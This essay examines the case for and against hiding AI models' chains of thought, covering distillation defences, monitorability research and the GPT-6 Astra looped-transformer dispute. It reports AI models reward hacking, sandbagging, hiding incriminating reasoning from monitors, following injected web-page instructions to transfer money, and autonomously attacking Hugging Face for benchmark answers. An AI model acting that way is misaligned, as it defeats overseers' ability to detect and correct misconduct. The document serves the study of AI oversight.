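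Anthropic's figures come from real traffic instead of a test. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens than before. This is the same estimate as its 90 to 99% reduction, and the range is wide, since copiers would get ten times as much text at 90% as at 99%. Anthropic calls the evidence early. The company can count only the extraction it recognises, and the estimate covers only its own platform, although customers can also reach Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

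Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack. 许 reports that the company has also given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away paying distillers, whose traffic came to trillions of tokens. The American security agencies' September advisory put the amount taken at billions of tokens. The two figures may measure different things, because software that uses an API often resends the whole conversation with every request, and the repeated text counts as traffic each time.

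### What the defences cost customers

The safeguards also burden honest customers, because the classifiers that look for extraction attempts sometimes block ordinary requests. Anthropic puts its rate of such mistakes below 0.1%, but a customer that sends a million requests a month could still lose up to a thousand. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for requests that these safeguards block, to make repeated attacks expensive. OpenAI's November report gives no rate of mistaken blocks, so outsiders can't judge how many ordinary requests were blocked in achieving its 0.2% figure.

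The larger burden falls on software that edits its own conversations. Suppose the shop's assistant has dealt with the late parcel, and the buyer then asks about a second order. To save money, the shop's software removes the long record of the first order from the conversation. That record came before the reasoning in which the model corrected six days to four, so OpenAI's server discards the reasoning. If the delivery charge comes up again, the model has to count the days again. The shop waits longer and pays for the reasoning a second time, and the new answer may be worse.

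Anthropic's API returns an error in the same situation, unless the customer has chosen to let it drop the affected reasoning and continue. Anthropic warns that dropping reasoning "can significantly increase output tokens" and recommends it only as a stopgap while customers rework their software. That rework can be substantial, because programs that run long tasks also insert reminders and swap tools partway through. Both companies now offer their own ways to shorten a conversation without losing the later reasoning. Customers who leave the history unchanged also get cheaper and faster requests, because the server can reuse earlier work.

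Users of Anthropic's own products, including Claude Code, don't have to change anything, while a competing programming tool built on Anthropic's API may need a redesign. This gives Anthropic an advantage over its own customers, though probably not an intended one.

Resellers face a stricter rule. OpenAI's usage policies of 20 November require anyone running a service that gives third parties direct access to its models to get approval first. A company that only builds the models into its own application does not need approval.

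O'Shei argues that the chain of thought often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, so hiding it lets a bad process run for longer before anyone notices.

Some researchers hope to avoid these drawbacks by showing customers reasoning that is hard to copy. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) remove the model's self-talk and reorder its intermediate conclusions. They report that this keeps the information people need and consistently disrupts distillation. The rewriting method in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* cut the small Qwen student's GSM8K score from 74.9% to 13.6%, not far above its score after training on answers alone.

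If results like these held up against a well-equipped rival, developers would have little commercial reason to show only a summary. They may not hold up, since the Qwen student had no reinforcement learning afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a copier can ignore the rewritten text and reconstruct reasoning from the answers. Readers would also still see an edited version of what the model wrote.

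### Is delay enough?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding the chain of thought does not prevent others from stealing a model's reasoning ability. A developer could accept this and still hide the chain of thought, because slowing rivals down may be enough. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A copy of the September model released three months later would have to compete with a better model. If distillation saves rivals as much time as Anthropic says, a defence that reduces that saving has commercial value even if every rival eventually succeeds.

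Nobody has published an estimate of how long hiding the reasoning delays a rival. The experiments measure how well a student model scores, and a rival might need either a week or half a year of extra reinforcement learning to close an eight-point gap. The delay probably depends on the rival. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, from a policy institute that favours government intervention, notes that large-scale distillation still takes substantial computing power. A company that makes up for missing reasoning with more reinforcement learning needs even more, so hiding should slow a rival that is short of chips more than one that has plenty.

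The delay also depends on what other developers do. Anthropic warns that copiers can switch to a less protected model, which would undo much of one company's effort. It also admits that doing nothing is easier because distillers are paying customers. IAPS calls the industry's defences "necessary, but insufficient". OpenAI shares information about attacks with other companies, but Moonshot and DeepSeek still return readable reasoning, so the delay can last only until a model with readable reasoning catches up.

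The developers have the stronger argument when a new model leads on long, difficult tasks. A gap of eight to ten points is worth having for a few months, even if it shrinks as the model ages. But when open-weight models already match an ability, hiding the chain of thought delays hardly anything.

Delay supports the commercial argument for hiding reasoning more than the security argument. A copied hacking ability can still do harm if it arrives six months late, long after the original has stopped earning a premium. The delay improves security only if defenders use those six months to find and fix the flaws the copy would exploit.

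## Does keeping reasoning private keep it candid?

The best safety argument for hiding a model's chain of thought is that publishing it gives the developer a motive to train the model to reason more presentably, because any ugly passage can embarrass the developer. A model trained that way may stop writing down what an overseer most needs to see.

When OpenAI launched o1, it argued that keeping the model's reasoning private would help keep it candid. The company hoped to monitor the chain of thought in future, for example for signs that a model was manipulating the user. This required the model to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies or to please users. But the company did not want to show users reasoning without that training, so it hid the chain of thought.

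OpenAI did not say how much this mattered compared with its commercial reasons. Whatever the motive, the argument depends on two testable claims: that training reasoning to look good makes it less informative, and that showing reasoning leads developers to train it that way.

### What happens when training punishes bad thoughts

Reinforcement learning normally rewards only the result, so a model's reasoning can contain things that would lower its reward if they appeared in its answer, such as an intention to cheat. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when models exploit a flaw in their tests, their reasoning often makes this explicit, with phrases like "Let's hack". This candor is why monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring actions and answers alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

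If a developer penalises such a passage, the penalty can remove the evidence of misconduct without stopping the misconduct. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) summarises their finding that models under direct pressure against "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving.

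The late parcel example shows how this could happen. The model didn't know the delivery type and wrote "Go with standard". Suppose that during training a monitor read the reasoning and lowered the reward for every unsupported guess. The model could avoid the penalty by asking the buyer about the delivery type, or by making the same guess without writing it down. The monitor would penalize neither, so training could strengthen either one. If it strengthened the silent guess, guesses would disappear from the monitor's reports, and the developer might well conclude that the problem was solved.

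Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model has to write down, which is harder to suppress, from reasoning that it merely tends to write down. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it must write down intermediate results. A long calculation therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. The model in the parcel example might need to write out its count of the working days, but it could easily leave out the guess.

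Training against a model's reasoning probably affects mainly the parts the model could leave out, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a 2026 post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. If so, a complicated plan would stay at least partly visible for longer than a passing admission would. But such admissions are valuable too, because they can reveal a model's aims before it has done anything wrong.

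It is an open question how much pressure causes this damage, and some training on reasoning may do good. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising the reasoning could substantially improve a model's behaviour. When OpenAI launched o1, it ruled out training the reasoning to comply with policy, but it also wrote that integrating its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach a model values. An early version of o1 responded safely to 93.4% of OpenAI's harder harmful prompts, against 71.4% for the older GPT-4o, although the two models differed in many other ways.

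The two statements are compatible if OpenAI taught o1 to consult safety rules but never penalised what it wrote while doing so. The distinction is small, though, because a model that learns rule-abiding reasoning from examples also learns what acceptable reasoning looks like. A developer could truthfully say that it puts no pressure on the reasoning and still have shaped it considerably.

### Does showing the reasoning lead to such training?

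Korbak and co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, considered whether developers should make reasoning visible so that users could report problems. They warned that this could backfire by putting developers under pressure to make the text "look safe" and to avoid legal and reputational trouble. They made no recommendation either way.

Developers' practice has been mixed. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning to everyone, and its paper on R1 describes a reward for harmlessness that covered the reasoning as well as the answer. This is what the candour argument predicts, though DeepSeek might have done the same if the reasoning had been hidden.

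OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning of its open-weight gpt-oss models, although anyone can read it. It said it hoped this would help others monitor the models and study monitorability. The risk of embarrassment was perhaps lower than it would be in ChatGPT, since other companies run the models and OpenAI tells them not to show users the unfiltered reasoning. Still, gpt-oss shows that a developer can publish reasoning without first training it to look good.

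Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a less certain example. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), which introduced the model's visible reasoning, explained that the company had not applied its usual character training to the reasoning because it wanted to give the model as much leeway as possible. Anthropic warned users that the reasoning would sound more detached than Claude's answers and would sometimes be wrong. But in a footnote to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that some earlier models had "some incentives to minimize harmful content" in their reasoning. It did not name these models, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be one of them.

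Showing the reasoning could also affect training unintentionally. Developers use people's ratings of responses to train a reward model, which predicts what people will like and then supplies rewards in later training. Korbak and colleagues point out that seeing the reasoning may influence these ratings. For example, a user might give a good answer a thumbs-down because the reasoning was rude. The reward model's predictions would then partly reflect that dislike, even if the model was never shown any reasoning.

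This is a more serious worry than deliberate cleaning up, because a well-meaning developer could do it by accident. A fairly simple remedy is to show users the reasoning but take training ratings only from people who saw the answer without it.

Hiding the reasoning from the public also leaves other pressures on it in place. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good can change the reasoning too. Anthropic suggested in 2025, as a much more speculative concern, that models might deliberately hide some thoughts if they learned in training that their thoughts would be shown. Hiding the reasoning from customers would not remove the main incentive to do this, which comes from the developer's power to retrain the model or shut it down.

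The candour argument therefore supports a rule against training on the reasoning, and a developer can follow that rule while showing the reasoning. Privacy may make the rule easier to follow when the developer is strongly tempted to break it. But that doesn't justify withholding the reasoning from auditors, because an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can't turn an odd passage into a public scandal. An audit would make the reasoning less candid only if the developer trained away whatever the auditors flagged, and the developer's own monitoring carries the same risk.

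### Harmful, confidential and misleading passages

Developers have other non-commercial reasons for hiding raw reasoning. A model deciding whether to answer a question about explosives might write out part of the answer before refusing. OpenAI warns people who run gpt-oss that the raw text may contain harmful content or reveal instructions they meant to keep private. Its guide to the models' output format says the reasoning does not meet the safety standards of the final answer, because OpenAI trained only the answer to meet them. The company recommends showing a summary instead and having the model that writes it block harmful material.

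The developers' warnings about these dangers include no good measurements. OpenAI does not say how often the problems it warns about occur, and Anthropic said only that Claude 3.7's reasoning might contain potentially harmful material "in rare cases", on subjects such as child safety, cyber attacks and dangerous weapons. Anthropic encrypted those passages and told users that the rest of the thought process was unavailable. The model could still use the hidden passages to reach a harmless answer. Anthropic could therefore withhold dangerous text without hiding all the reasoning, although any such filter will miss some passages.

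Raw reasoning can reveal confidential instructions, but that risk falls mostly on the developer's customer. Suppose the online shop tells its assistant not to mention refunds unless a buyer asks. The raw reasoning could easily repeat this instruction, and the shop wouldn't want buyers to read it. The shop therefore has a good reason to hide the reasoning from buyers, but this is a poor reason for the developer to hide it from the shop, which wrote the instruction. The same goes for personal data from the shop's records. The developer has a stronger claim to withhold instructions it added itself.

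Anthropic also worried that attackers could use visible reasoning to plan better jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A filter for dangerous content wouldn't help much, because a passage explaining why the model is about to refuse may be harmless in itself and still help an attacker work out what to change in the next attempt. This seems a better reason to withhold the full text from anonymous users, but Anthropic did not measure how much attackers gain from seeing it.

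Readers may also mistake the reasoning for a full and accurate explanation of the model's decisions. Anthropic's results in early 2025 suggested that models "very often" make decisions based on factors they don't discuss in their thinking, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss's reasoning can contain hallucinations. A summary doesn't solve this, because the summarising model works from the same text. It may make the problem worse by leaving out signs of doubt, as the summary in the parcel example left out the guess.

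### Why Anthropic stopped showing it

When Anthropic made Claude 3.7's reasoning visible in February 2025, it said this would help users understand and check the model's answers. It also cited a safety benefit, since its researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to spot possible deception. But it called the display a research preview and said it would weigh the pros and cons again for later models, because jailbreaks and hidden thoughts would matter more as Claude became more capable.

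Three months later, Claude 4 came with summaries of its reasoning. Anthropic told customers in its documentation that the reason was "preventing misuse", and it still used those words in November 2026. The documentation doesn't specify whether misuse means jailbreaking, harmful passages, distillation or all of them. It also doesn't mention candour, which Anthropic had raised as a possible concern in the February before Claude 4's release.

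At the Claude 4 launch, Anthropic told customers who needed raw reasoning for "advanced prompt engineering" to ask its sales staff about Developer Mode, which would give them full access. So it did not then believe that outside readers would inevitably make the reasoning less candid. A few approved customers do create less public pressure than millions of users, but the same is true of a few approved researchers.

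### Can outsiders tell whether it was left alone?

If developers hide a model's reasoning to keep it candid, the public gives up information in exchange for a benefit that only the developer can confirm. Hidden reasoning may be candid, or the developer may have trained it to look good anyway, and a customer who sees only a summary has little means of telling which.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has therefore called on AI companies to disclose whether and how they train on the chain of thought. He suggests that if the details would reveal too much, companies could share them with an independent party such as the evaluator METR, which could publish its conclusions.

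Companies have begun to do some of this, a little haphazardly. On 5 December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's reasoning. But a developer can break such a policy by mistake, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both since admitted doing.

| Models | What happened | How much training it affected |
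|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic exposed the reasoning to the signals that guide training, apparently because it had not settled whether to avoid this | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error exposed the reasoning near the end of training | Under 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Another technical error let the code that sets rewards see the reasoning | About 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes |
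| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Models that graded its work could see the reasoning | 1.5% of attempts in the affected part of training |

Redwood Research thinks Anthropic could have caught its largest error with a few hours' work by checking 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes were faulty, a sample of 100 would miss the problem only about once in 4,000 tries (0.92^100 ≈ 0.0002). The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error in Opus 4.6. For cases like that, Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning and seeing whether the reward changes.

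Anthropic does not know whether the 8% error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the cases with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since it also affected Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview is a much more capable model. Anthropic removed some text from its published account of the error to protect its intellectual property, but promised to show that text to some outside reviewers.

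OpenAI's mistake shows how little outsiders can verify on their own. In its post on Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then announced that it, too, had let graders see the reasoning of several recent models. The company found the problem by building a system to search its past training runs.

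OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' scores on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately let reasoning influence the reward. Most of these exposed more samples than the accident had, but the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change. This is some evidence that small amounts of pressure are less damaging than Baker's result might suggest.

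Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. But the review describes how the tests could have missed serious damage. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those cases. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall (the review's figure is ten times too high). The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, which would leave its monitorability score unchanged. Redwood estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the training suppressed something of this kind.

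Whether so few examples could matter depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did in total. OpenAI knows the total but left it out because it considers the figure commercially sensitive. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought the scenario was unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood found the company's case reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" for those who suspect it of choosing evidence selectively.

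Accidents may not be the main problem. Developers often train new models on text from older ones, so a model can inherit guarded reasoning from a predecessor whose training put pressure on its reasoning. Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do. Greenblatt thinks this is largely due to training, but mostly to ordinary training on outputs, which also affects the reasoning because Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answers. A truthful statement that a developer never trained on a model's reasoning would not rule out either effect.

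If outsiders could see models' reasoning, they could look for signs that it was becoming less candid, though they couldn't be sure, because clean reasoning can come from a well-behaved model or from one that has learned to leave things out. They could give successive models the same tasks, including some that encourage cheating, and compare how often each model cheats with how often it admits cheating in its reasoning. If admissions became rarer but cheating did not, they would have good reason to ask what had changed in training. With only summaries, they couldn't tell whether the change was in the reasoning or in the model that summarised it.

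## What does reasoning reveal that answers do not?

In July 2026, several OpenAI models, with no person directing them, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large library of AI models and data. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), one model broke in to get the answers to a benchmark test. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*).

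The case for outside access depends on raw reasoning often containing information about a model's behaviour that a reader could not get from the model's actions and answers, and on this remaining true as models improve.

### Why a plan tends to appear in the text

Korbak and colleagues base their argument on the limit to how many steps a transformer can take in sequence without writing. The limit exists because each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of the layers below. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes it out, because the written text re-enters at the bottom layer when the model produces its next token. On a long task, the text therefore serves as the model's working memory.

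The researchers think models mostly use words in their reasoning as people do because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they learn to reason. If models gave words private meanings, people would gain little from reading their reasoning. The researchers also think that many of the worst things a model could do, such as sabotage or secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, would take long planning. If so, the planning would have to pass through text that people can read.

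Korbak and colleagues discuss how each step of the argument can fail. More reinforcement learning could make the text less like ordinary English, and new designs could let models reason at length without writing. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI with important tasks. Even when a model has to write some of its reasoning down, the text may look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the network.

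Models also write down things they could have left out. One model that fell for instructions planted on a web page wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A log of its actions would show a transfer, which might well be legitimate. The reasoning shows that the order didn't come from the user. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far depends on these optional disclosures and how much on reasoning the model needed to write down. The difference matters because a later model could stop including the optional ones.

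### How OpenAI measured it

In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In each evaluation, a second model, the monitor, tries to infer something about the first model's behaviour. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and answers, or everything. The evaluations fall into three kinds, each illustrated here with an invented example about the late parcel.

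| Kind of test | What the testers do | What the monitor must work out | Late-parcel version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing in the task and see whether the model behaves differently | Whether the change influenced the model | Add a note that the buyer is a regular customer and see whether refunds become more common |
| Process | Pick a problem with only a few possible solutions | Which steps the model took | Find out whether the model counted working days or calendar days |
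| Outcome property | Pick a property of the result that testers can check reliably | Whether the result has it | Find out whether the refund depends on a delivery type missing from the record |

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the score, called g-mean², as the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) multiplied by its specificity (the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag). Suppose the shop's assistant guesses the delivery type in 100 conversations and doesn't guess in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the guesses and 10 of the other conversations scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags conversations by coin toss scores about 0.25.

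Intervention tests need a correction, because the model would sometimes have acted the same way without the intervention. If the note about the regular customer raises the refund rate from 20% to 80%, the note accounts for at least (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 75% of the refunds, and a good monitor need not attribute the rest to it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore divides the share of refunds that the monitor attributes to the note by 0.75 and caps the score at 1. A monitor that attributes 60% of the refunds to the note would score 0.8.

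OpenAI found that monitors reading the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors reading only actions and final outputs. It published the gap as charts, without a single overall figure. Extra thinking time also helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning. Someone with only the answers can therefore make up for some of the disadvantage by studying them harder, but would gain less from that effort than someone with the reasoning.

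OpenAI also asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". This made the models easier to monitor, but the improvement was smaller when the monitor could read only the reply and not the reasoning before it. OpenAI concluded that models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user". A customer who asks a model to explain itself today gets the reply and, at best, a summary of the reasoning behind it.

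Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can match a large one that reasons briefly. OpenAI found that the small model is then easier to monitor but costs more to run, and it calls the extra cost a "monitorability tax". Monitorability didn't change much in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs.

The tests behind these results are artificial, models may recognise them as tests, and each covers a single aspect of behaviour. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI also mostly tested its own models. The three outside models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and Kimi K2 Thinking, all of which exposed their full reasoning.

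Scores like these can also mislead. OpenAI's original paper showed monitorability falling late in one training run on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the fall to chance. OpenAI had run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. On some problems, luck alone made the model look as if it was sandbagging, and a monitor that correctly saw no sandbagging lost marks. The new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether there was any effect and scores the monitor on the rest. From about step 600 of the training run, too few problems passed this check for OpenAI to report a score. Anyone who saw only the original curve would have worried about a decline that probably never happened. OpenAI has since released the code and most of the test data,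 so outsiders can run similar checks on models whose reasoning they can read.

### Hints that go unmentioned

The best-known evidence against trusting the reasoning comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Someone reading the full raw text would usually have been misled about why the model chose its answer.

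Korbak and colleagues object that such tests mostly use simple questions and don't separate the reasoning a model needs to write down from the reasoning it writes down anyway. A model can pick an option that a hint points to without writing out any reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models leave out easy steps, but it doesn't show that a model could carry out a long plan without writing any of it down.

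Guan and colleagues instead argue that faithfulness is the wrong standard, and that an overseer should ask whether the text is enough to predict the behaviour in question. A model doing a long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the fact can still follow it. This argument is reasonable for multiplication, but it doesn't address the missing hints, because a monitor can't fill in an influence it doesn't know about.

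There is also evidence against the reply about easy tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) requires reasoning to be monitorable only where the model needed it to reach the answer, and requires the text to reveal only the key factors behind the answer, not every detail. Monitoring still failed in some of these cases. This could happen without any attempt to hide something, as with the guess about the delivery type in the parcel example, which affects the refund but takes no working. Even when a model has to write out reasoning to reach its answer, the text may omit the part an overseer wants.

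The hint experiment undermines a user's trust in a single explanation more than it undermines oversight by many readers. If a model mentions a bad influence only a quarter of the time, a user who reads one affected conversation will probably miss it. Somebody who reads ten has a 94% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.75^10), if the mentions are independent. They may not be, because a model could consistently leave out one kind of influence. An admission is strong evidence of a bad influence, but a lack of admissions is only weak evidence that there is none, even across many conversations.

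### Can a model control what its reasoning shows?

Haphazard omissions would be much less worrying than deliberate ones. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, examined whether models can leave things out deliberately. Waiting for a model to hide something would be a hard way to test this, so the researchers gave models harmless instructions about the style of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, and counted how often they complied. They called the ability to follow such instructions controllability.

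Across the suite's more than 13,000 tasks, the 13 models' compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Often a model's reasoning contained a statement that it was breaking the instruction, and the model then kept breaking it. The problem was specific to the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, an account of the same research, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 61.9% of the time in its final outputs but 2.7% of the time in its reasoning.

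Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced that control, and in one small open-weight model trained on mathematics it fell by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised it slightly. OpenAI found these results reassuring, but said it did not know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low. It proposed to keep measuring controllability as an early warning.

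The warning came within six months.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, the technology publication The Information had reported that Astra used recurrent depth, a design also known as a looped transformer. In an ordinary transformer, each token goes through each layer once. In a looped one, the output of a block of layers goes back into that block, perhaps several times, before the model writes anything. A hypothetical model with 60 layers that ran 20 of them three times would put each token through 100 layers of computation. The model could then do more sequential computation without producing text, which weakens the first step of Korbak and colleagues' argument.

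The main attraction of looped transformers is lower computing cost. Kahn reports that, in published studies, they matched ordinary transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power. Kahn also notes that a model that does less of its reasoning in text is harder to copy by distillation. A developer worried about copying therefore has some commercial reason to prefer a design whose reasoning is harder for its own monitors to read.

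Several facts about Astra are well established, largely because OpenAI disclosed them. OpenAI's researchers say the model uses recurrent depth to a limited extent. *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the system card (the technical report OpenAI published with the model) as acknowledging that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models on its standard evaluations. On some tests, monitorability stayed almost perfect.

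Controllability rose steeply. When chains of thought were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied with the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found it by far the best GPT model at this. By the post's estimate, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 30 minutes, compared with the 5 to 9 minutes its general ability would have suggested. UK AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. It had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

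However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it has to write down. OpenAI gave the model extra mathematical tasks to do without a monitor noticing, and a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions always detected them. OpenAI uses that kind of monitor in practice, and Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper and by then at OpenAI, said such monitors still worked reliably. The post responds that this evidence is more limited than it seems, since reasoning can be useful for a bad purpose without being incriminating. Korbak and colleagues had made much the same point in 2025.

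People disagree about the cause. OpenAI attributes the drop to a jump in intelligence, and denies that the architecture or direct training pressure on the reasoning caused it. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said that the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. The site also summarises Raschka (2026), *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, which largely sides with OpenAI. Raschka, a machine-learning writer, thinks a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol, another GPT-5.6 model, to reach similar performance, and nobody called Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

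Raschka's explanation accounts for the length of the reasoning but not for controllability, because the 60.9% and 16.1% figures are for chains of thought of about the same length. Pachocki's figure is useful, but it compares Astra with GPT-4, released in 2023, so it doesn't show how much depth OpenAI added between Sol and Astra, when the drop occurred.

The LessWrong post accepts that greater ability explains a large part of the decline but argues that the rest is too large to fit the trend. It adds that OpenAI found in March that reinforcement learning reduces controllability, whereas Astra's rose during training. The post suggests that, besides recurrent depth, the training data may have contributed, since it may now include many accounts of AI companies monitoring their models' reasoning. This is plausible, but the post gives no direct evidence. The cleanest test of the loops' role would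 be to train the same model with and without them, which only OpenAI can do for Astra.

Many critics worried less about Astra than about what might follow it. Before Pachocki commented, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, argued that other companies might go further with such designs even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki was in an awkward position because, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, he had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability. He wanted to keep confused reporting from setting off a race into unmonitorable designs, but he told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts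 would keep getting harder.

### Why the decline will probably continue

Two months later, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two stand-ins for monitorability, how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. They found that models did better without written reasoning when the base model had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text better, and after some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

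This partly supports both sides of the September dispute. Architecture can matter, so the critics had reason to object to recurrent depth as a precedent. But a developer could avoid loops entirely and still lose monitorability by training better base models. Better prediction is the main purpose of scaling, and no developer is likely to give it up to keep the reasoning readable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning.

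The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the one from March. Perhaps what held for a small model trained only on mathematics doesn't hold for a frontier model, whose training is much larger and more varied. Either way, OpenAI's reassurance in March didn't last long, and there is little reason to expect a reassuring result from one generation of models to hold for the next.

It is harder to say how much monitoring the industry has lost, because the proxy measures are imperfect, as Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction the models had to follow and the monitoring test the researchers used. So although a rise in controllability from 16% to 61% is a bad sign, nobody can convert it into a number of missed incidents.

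Measurements from outside the companies give similar results. In December 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

This may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor as the judge. The researchers first made the reasoning of three test models less informative, and the extra training then improved monitorability in all three. Nobody has shown that it would work on a model like Astra, and it has the usual risks of training on the reasoning.

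### What this means for access

Declining monitorability weakens the case for disclosure. The benefit of reading the reasoning is how much more a monitor catches with it than from actions and answers alone. With Astra, that benefit seems to have shrunk, because the reasoning became less revealing while monitors that saw only Astra's actions reportedly did better than before. If this continues, the reasoning outsiders ask for will reveal less each year, and developers will still have commercial reasons to withhold it.

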